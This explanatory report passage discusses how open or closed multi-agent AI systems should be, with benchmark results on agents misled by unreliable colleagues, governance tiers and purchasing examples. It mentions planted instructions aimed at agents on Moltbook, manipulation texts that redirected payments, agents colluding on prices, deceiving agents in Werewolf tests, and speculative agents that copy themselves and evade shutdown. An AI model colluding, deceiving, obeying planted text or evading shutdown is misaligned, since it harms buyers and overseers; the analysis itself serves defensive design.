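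Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Perfect Teammates*, tested 13 newer models with a colleague that was unreliable but not hostile. A main agent had to choose among three candidates using facts that only its colleagues held. In each of 1,000 tasks, one colleague could give a plausible fact from the wrong context, leave out a necessary detail or miss the first request. For example, when asked whether somebody passed a security check in March, the colleague might report the result for April. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

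| Main agent | Reliable colleagues | Wrong context | Missing detail | Missed request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.7 | 45.8 | 77.0 | 97.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.7 | 90.7 | 95.7 | 95.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.3 | 74.1 | 88.5 | 99.1 |
| Hy4 | 98.8 | 91.2 | 99.3 | 96.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.6 | 14.5 | 73.8 | 89.3 |

These models coped well when a colleague did not reply, but they often accepted a confident answer to the wrong question. In more than half of the tasks with such an answer, GPT-5.6 Sol never asked a corrective question, though the colleague would have given the right fact if asked explicitly. A hostile colleague could repeat the falsehood instead, so these results probably understate the damage one would do.

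### Whether training can remove these weaknesses

Many of these weaknesses look like defects of particular models. The texts that redirected GPT-4o's payments hardly affected Sonnet 4.5, and the strongest models in Liang and Xu's negotiations accepted no loss-making contracts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 are almost equally accurate with reliable colleagues, but 45 points apart when a colleague answers the wrong question. That gap must come from how they check evidence, not from their ability to solve the task, and developers can try to train models to check evidence better.

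General progress may not be enough to produce such habits. Karten and colleagues scored 20 models on a combination of market stability, resistance to fraud, survival and profit. Larger models did not reliably score higher. Mistral 7B scored 0.57, while the much larger Gemma 3 27B scored 0.35. Training on these markets raised the score of a nine-billion-parameter model from 0.47 to 0.79, the highest in the study. Most of that gain probably came from pricing behaviour, because the model's rate of detecting false sellers rose only from 88% to 92%.

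A less hopeful reading is that helpfulness towards strangers is itself exploitable, and that new outsiders will keep finding ways to use it. The bias towards first proposals supports this, since it appeared in every model tested, including the one that best resisted manipulation. The negotiators that made concessions when they knew what the other side wanted also support it. The manipulation tests, moreover, used fixed texts. In Go, KataGo's defences worked against known attacks but failed against newly trained ones, and a business that kept revising its description might likewise find one that works on Sonnet 4.5. Training against attackers that adapt, as in *GPT-Red*, reduces this risk but cannot rule out that some text would still work.

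Not all helpful behaviour is a weakness, though. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) found that warmth, dominance and planning all contributed to good performance in a large competition between negotiating agents. An agent can therefore be friendly and still compare every offer before accepting one. Training may well stop agents from conceding too easily, but they will still need to act on what strangers write. An assistant can't find out which restaurants have live music without relying on their messages, and it will sometimes believe false ones.

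Making an agent more suspicious also makes it miss honest deals. The buyer that Karten and colleagues trained bought from false sellers 11% of the time, but it bought from honest sellers only 17% to 33% of the time. Some of these missed purchases weren't mistakes, since a buyer could take at most one car per round and some honest offers were poor value. Still, a buyer can get a high detection rate by rejecting nearly everything, so developers who report that rate should also report how many good deals the agent refused.

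How suspicious an agent should be depends on how common dishonest strangers are. Suppose an agent gains 2 from an honest deal, loses 10 from a dishonest one, and gets 0 if it refuses. Suppose also that a filter blocks 90% of dishonest offers but 20% of honest ones.

| Share of offers that are dishonest | Average per offer without the filter | Average per offer with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.88 | 1.57 |
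| 4.3% | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 1.34 |

When the rate of cheating is below about 4.3%, the filter loses more in honest deals than it saves in fraud. An agent trained only in markets full of cheats may therefore do badly among mostly honest strangers.

An agent can lose less by asking another question than by refusing. Claude Opus 5 averaged 3.99 rounds of communication when a colleague's answer came from the wrong context, and 2.18 when all its colleagues were reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol also averaged 2.18 rounds with reliable colleagues, so Opus 5's greater care added no rounds when nothing was wrong. With a dishonest stranger, the agent would have to ask somebody else or check the answer against a record that the stranger cannot change.

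## Choosing how far to open a system

An agent needs to be more suspicious the more dishonest strangers it meets. The system's operator can influence that number by deciding who may take part and whose agents participants may use. Davidsson (2001) distinguished four arrangements in *Categories of Artificial Societies*.

| Type of society | Who may take part | Who supplies the agent |
|---|---|---|
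| Open | Anyone | The participant |
| Semi-open | Anyone whose agent follows the stated rules, or promises to | The participant |
| Semi-closed | Anyone, through an agent of a predefined type | The operator |
| Closed | Nobody from outside | The designer |

Davidsson argues that open societies offer flexibility while closed ones offer stability and trust. The two intermediate types are for systems that need some of each.

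The World Wide Web is open in this sense because anyone with a connection can start a browser or a server without asking permission. A semi-open society has a gatekeeper. In Kazaa, a file-sharing network of the early 2000s, this was a central server that registered each user's program, whoever had written it. Registration showed the owner who was connected but didn't ensure that every program served the owner's interests. Kazaa's owner earned money from advertising software bundled with its own program, but other programmers released versions without the advertising, and the owner had little success suppressing them.

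In a semi-closed society, people ask the operator to create an agent for them. A travel service might take a customer's dates, destination and maximum price, then start an agent on its own computers to find and book a ticket. The service writes every agent's decision procedure, so the system is closed in design even though its agents work for different people.

No customer of this service can bring in an agent that ignores the booking rules, but customers can still lie to the agents that represent them. If two customers want the last seat and the agents give it to whoever needs it more urgently, both have a reason to claim an emergency. The operator still needs rules that reward honesty, such as the second-price auction. Customers also have to tell the operator the most they would pay, which they could keep private if they ran their own agents.

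### How much passes between a system and the outside

Admission is only one aspect of openness. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers another, permeability, which is how far events in a set of agent markets can affect the rest of the economy, and the reverse. A trading tournament that anyone may enter, but that uses play money, has open admission and low permeability. A closed group of agents that sets prices at one company's petrol stations has high permeability, because every driver who fills up there pays those prices.

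The main reason to limit permeability is to contain a crisis. In the "flash crash" of 2010, to which automated trading contributed, US shares temporarily lost roughly $1 trillion. Tomašev and colleagues worry that a similar crash among AI agents could spread to the wider economy. They suggest dividing agent markets into partly isolated sections, or giving agents their own currency and supervising its exchange for ordinary money.

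Suppose a firm converts $10,000 into such a currency and its agents cannot borrow. A crash in the agent markets can then cost the firm at most $10,000 directly, while agents with access to its bank account could lose more. If converting the currency back takes a day, the firm also has a day to catch a thief, but honest sellers have to wait too. Tomašev and colleagues say a completely sealed agent economy would be useless, so some exchange has to remain possible.

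Tomašev and colleagues say people can design an agent economy's permeability, but no single actor controls it because it results from many separate choices. One firm can restrict its own agents to a separate currency, but the economy stays exposed if competitors' agents keep trading in dollars. Limiting permeability therefore requires coordination. Without coordination, they expect a large and highly permeable agent economy to develop unplanned.

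### Three tiers of governance

Reid and colleagues sort agent systems into tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents share. A firm can therefore be in several tiers at once, depending on whom each of its agents deals with.

| Tier | Basis for trust between agents | Failures that become important | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance: one organisation governs every agent | The organisation knows where each agent came from | Errors that spread between agents or arise from their interaction | The organisation |
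| Federated governance: several organisations share a framework | The framework binds the agents' owners | Conflicting meanings, deceptive bargaining, collusion, overuse of shared resources, commitments that one side cannot undo | Each organisation for its own agents, and the framework for dealings between them |
| Open environments: no common authority | Claims that an agent can verify, if there are any | False identities, attacks through public tools, agents that nobody can shut down | Each organisation for its own agents, voluntary groups for their members, and nobody for the rest |

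Suppose a manufacturer uses agents to buy computer servers. At first, it owns all the agents. Agents in its departments send requests to a purchasing agent, which prepares an order, and an employee places it with the firm's regular supplier. The agents may misread one another, as in any system with a single owner, but the firm can redesign the request form, correct the records or stop an agent without asking anyone else.

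The manufacturer then joins an online marketplace where its purchasing agent negotiates with sellers' agents. This is federated governance, and the marketplace sets the framework. Participants, such as partners in a joint project, can also write a framework themselves. Reid and colleagues compare this tier to international aviation, where shared rules let aircraft fly between countries with separate regulators.

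A purchase negotiated over several days can go wrong if the buyer's agent checks its spending limit only at the start. In one example, a buyer authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000. During the negotiation, a manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it in the company's access system. The agent doesn't check again, so it agrees to a price above the new limit.

If the agent had bought the servers from another department, the manufacturer could have cancelled the transfer. An outside seller may already have shipped them, so the manufacturer has to use the marketplace's dispute process. The manufacturer could have prevented the mistake by making its agent recheck the limit before committing. The marketplace could have helped by requiring both sides to confirm the terms and by allowing time to cancel. The manufacturer could not have imposed these rules on the seller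 by itself.

The marketplace also has to define what words mean. A required field for the delivery deadline prevents an agent from leaving the date out. But the seller's agent may enter the day the servers leave its warehouse, while the buyer's agent reads it as the day they arrive. Because the field is filled in, neither agent has reason to ask what the date means.

Some failures in a shared market benefit the organisations whose agents cause them. Sellers' pricing agents may each learn that rivals match every price cut, and settle on high prices without communicating. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, which found that margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by roughly 36% after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. Those algorithms were not language models, but language-model agents have also colluded in simulations. A seller that profits from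 collusion has little reason to stop its agent, so the marketplace has to compare prices across sellers and require each seller to monitor its own agents.

Finally, the manufacturer lets its purchasing agent search the public internet, where it meets sellers that have signed no common agreement. It may also use tools written by strangers. Reid and colleagues imagine a purchasing agent that finds a product-comparison service in a public directory. If the service favours certain products or copies the buyer's data, no review board will remove it and the buyer has nowhere to complain.

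Among servers that offer tools to agents, the share showing signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later, according to work by the UK's AI Security Institute. The manufacturer therefore cannot assume that a person has reviewed the tools, though AI authorship doesn't make them dishonest. A digital signature would let its agent check who published a tool, but not whether the publisher was honest.

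Strangers already target agents that read public pages. Reid and colleagues cite an assessment of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for agents reading the posts. Other dangers in this tier are more speculative. Reid and colleagues discuss agents that copy themselves and evade shutdown, and groups of agents that take control of the registries other agents depend on. Reid and colleagues say that no one has yet seen agents shape or capture their infrastructure at scale.

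The table shows how the manufacturer's protections change as it opens its purchasing.

| Protection | Its own agents only | Marketplace | Public internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | The firm enforces it | The firm enforces it, and the marketplace can require confirmation | The firm enforces it alone |
| Meaning of terms | The firm decides | The marketplace decides | Only agents that adopt the same voluntary standard share definitions |
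| Record of a deal | One set of logs | Each side's logs, which the marketplace can combine | The firm's own logs and any signed messages |
| Cancelling a purchase | The firm reverses it | A cancellation period or dispute process | Depends on the seller, the payment provider or a court |
| Testing | All the agents together | Joint tests with sellers' agents | Simulated sellers, including hostile ones |
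| Dealing with a bad agent | The firm stops it | The marketplace suspends it | The firm refuses to deal with it |

The spending limit is the only protection the manufacturer controls in every setting. In the marketplace, it gives up sole control of most other protections and gains some it didn't previously need, such as a dispute process. On the public internet, it loses the marketplace's help but does not regain the control it had over its own agents.

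### Restricted agents and hardened agents

An organisation that sends agents into an open environment has two main choices, according to Reid and colleagues. It can restrict an agent so tightly that a hostile stranger can do little with it, or build a general-purpose agent that can deal with strangers safely.

A restricted agent has few tools, a narrow goal and fixed procedures. The Australian hardware retailer Bunnings, for example, has one that helps customers choose products. The manufacturer could limit its purchasing agent to collecting quotes on a standard form and have an employee place every order. A dishonest seller could still submit a false quote, but it could not talk the agent into paying. The agent would also miss offers that don't fit the form, such as one to lease the servers for less than they cost to buy.

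If a general-purpose agent considers the lease, Reid and colleagues recommend that it treat all counterparties as potentially hostile, however cooperative they seem. Its owner should test it against people playing hostile sellers and cap how much it can spend and how quickly it can act. The agent can establish trust only by finding counterparties that use the same voluntary standards and checking their claims through shared services, such as identity registries. Reid and colleagues call this polycentric governance, because several independent authorities operate in the same area.

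Agents struggle to judge strangers by their conduct. Reid and colleagues cite a test based on the party game Werewolf, in which some players hide their identity and the others try to find them. The deceiving agents won 70% of games, although the game is roughly balanced when competent people play it. A general-purpose agent therefore needs outside evidence about who it is dealing with, but the identity and reputation services that could supply this evidence are still immature. A firm can build a restricted agent without waiting for those services.

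Most organisations that Reid and colleagues consulted, including online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, had been cautious. In mid-2026, organisations had several agents but still rarely set them up to coordinate. The main exception was programming, where one agent often launches others to work on parts of a task. Agents that served customers usually had narrow roles, and when several shared a job, often only one was active at a time.

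These consultations covered a selection of firms in a fast-changing market, so they don't show how common each arrangement was across the economy. They do suggest that Reid and colleagues' account of the two more open tiers is partly a forecast. In the purchasing examples from current practice, mostly people still represented the suppliers. For instance, agents from the software company Pactum negotiate with Walmart's suppliers, but people respond on the suppliers' behalf.

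A firm can also move into a more open tier without noticing, when a customer sends an agent to a service built for people. The firm could offer agents a separate interface, but it could not make them use it.

### The case for opening

Supporters of open systems emphasise trade. Tomašev and colleagues describe a robot that pays another owner's robot to do a task near it. Suppose the first robot would need 20 minutes to cross a building and do the job, and the second could do it in 2. Any payment worth between 2 and 20 minutes of work leaves both owners better off. A closed fleet would have to send its own robot. Scientific agents that need another organisation's data or equipment can gain from trade in the same way.

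Trade also lets agents specialise. Tomašev and colleagues argue that if agents are paid according to their contribution to a result, they will concentrate on what they do well. A company with a closed system has to build every skill it needs or do without. In an open system, an assistant could hire a specialist for each part of a market study, a kind of service that *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* envisages.

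An open system also lets buyers benefit from competition, since they can leave a supplier whose prices rise or whose work gets worse. They also don't depend on a single owner to keep the whole system running. That independence requires common standards, but Reid and colleagues warn that agent developers may adopt incompatible ones, which would tie customers to one developer. Similarly, the manufacturer could stop depending on its regular supplier but come to depend on the marketplace instead.

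Tomašev and colleagues also question whether central control can survive competition. They cite a traffic study in which planners that directly controlled most vehicles could not both make participation worthwhile for each individual and withstand competitors. In that setting, maximising total benefit required decentralised competition.

In the two-road example described earlier, passengers sent down the slow road under the best plan would have reason to switch to a rival company that always used the fast one. The plan therefore lasts only if those passengers cannot leave, or if they receive something in return. Tomašev and colleagues present the traffic result as a motivation for using markets, but it doesn't show that competition is better in every system.

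### The case for staying closed

Those who prefer closed systems value predictability. When one team decides which agents interact and why, it can predict much of what they will do. An open market can become unstable even if every agent behaves sensibly. Reid and colleagues give the example of consumers' agents that all switch to the cheapest energy company. The company raises its price when demand jumps, so the agents all move to the next company, which does the same. A single designer could spread the switches over a month.

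Responsibility is also clearer in a closed system. If the manufacturer's own agents order the wrong servers, the manufacturer is responsible even if it cannot tell which agent made the mistake. In the energy market, by contrast, customers may face unstable prices even though no company or agent did anything wrong by itself, so a harmed customer would struggle to say who should pay.

A closed system also has no strangers to guard against, which saves money. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* says that an open system needs common protocols, a way to register and find agents, checks on the tools they use, and oversight of the whole system. It also needs zero-trust security, which means checking every request, whoever sends it. A closed system needs some of these protections against its own errors, but it can identify its agents in much simpler ways.

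Another concern in an open market is that some agents are more capable than others. Stronger models tend to get better deals, and Tomašev and colleagues expect this gap to matter more if assistants negotiate constantly on their owners' behalf. They suggest giving every user the same budget of agent currency to bid for shared resources, so that nobody should prefer another user's purchases and leftover currency to their own. But they acknowledge that a more capable agent might still bid more effectively or make better use of what it buys.

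The manufacturer can weigh these arguments by comparing what each arrangement is likely to cost. Suppose a server costs $10,000 from the regular supplier, $9,200 in the marketplace and $8,500 from a stranger online. In the marketplace, 2% of orders fail, but the manufacturer gets its money back and buys from the regular supplier instead. That gives an average cost of $9,216. If a stranger fails to deliver, the manufacturer loses its $8,500 and still has to pay the regular supplier $10,000. When a share q of strangers' orders fail, the average cost is therefore

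8,500 + 10,000q dollars.

Buying from strangers is cheaper than using the regular supplier if fewer than 15% of the strangers' orders fail, and cheaper than using the marketplace if fewer than about 7% do. If checking each stranger costs $300, these limits fall to 12% and about 4%. A few successful trial orders would not show that the failure rate is this low, because a dishonest seller may deliver small orders and then cheat on a large one.

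The manufacturer could use different arrangements for different purchases, buying cables from strangers, servers in the marketplace and specialised equipment from its regular supplier. To keep the strangers' messages away from its other agents, it could have one agent read them and fill in a form with the product, price and delivery date. That agent would have no power to pay, and ordinary code would check the form before the purchasing agent saw it.
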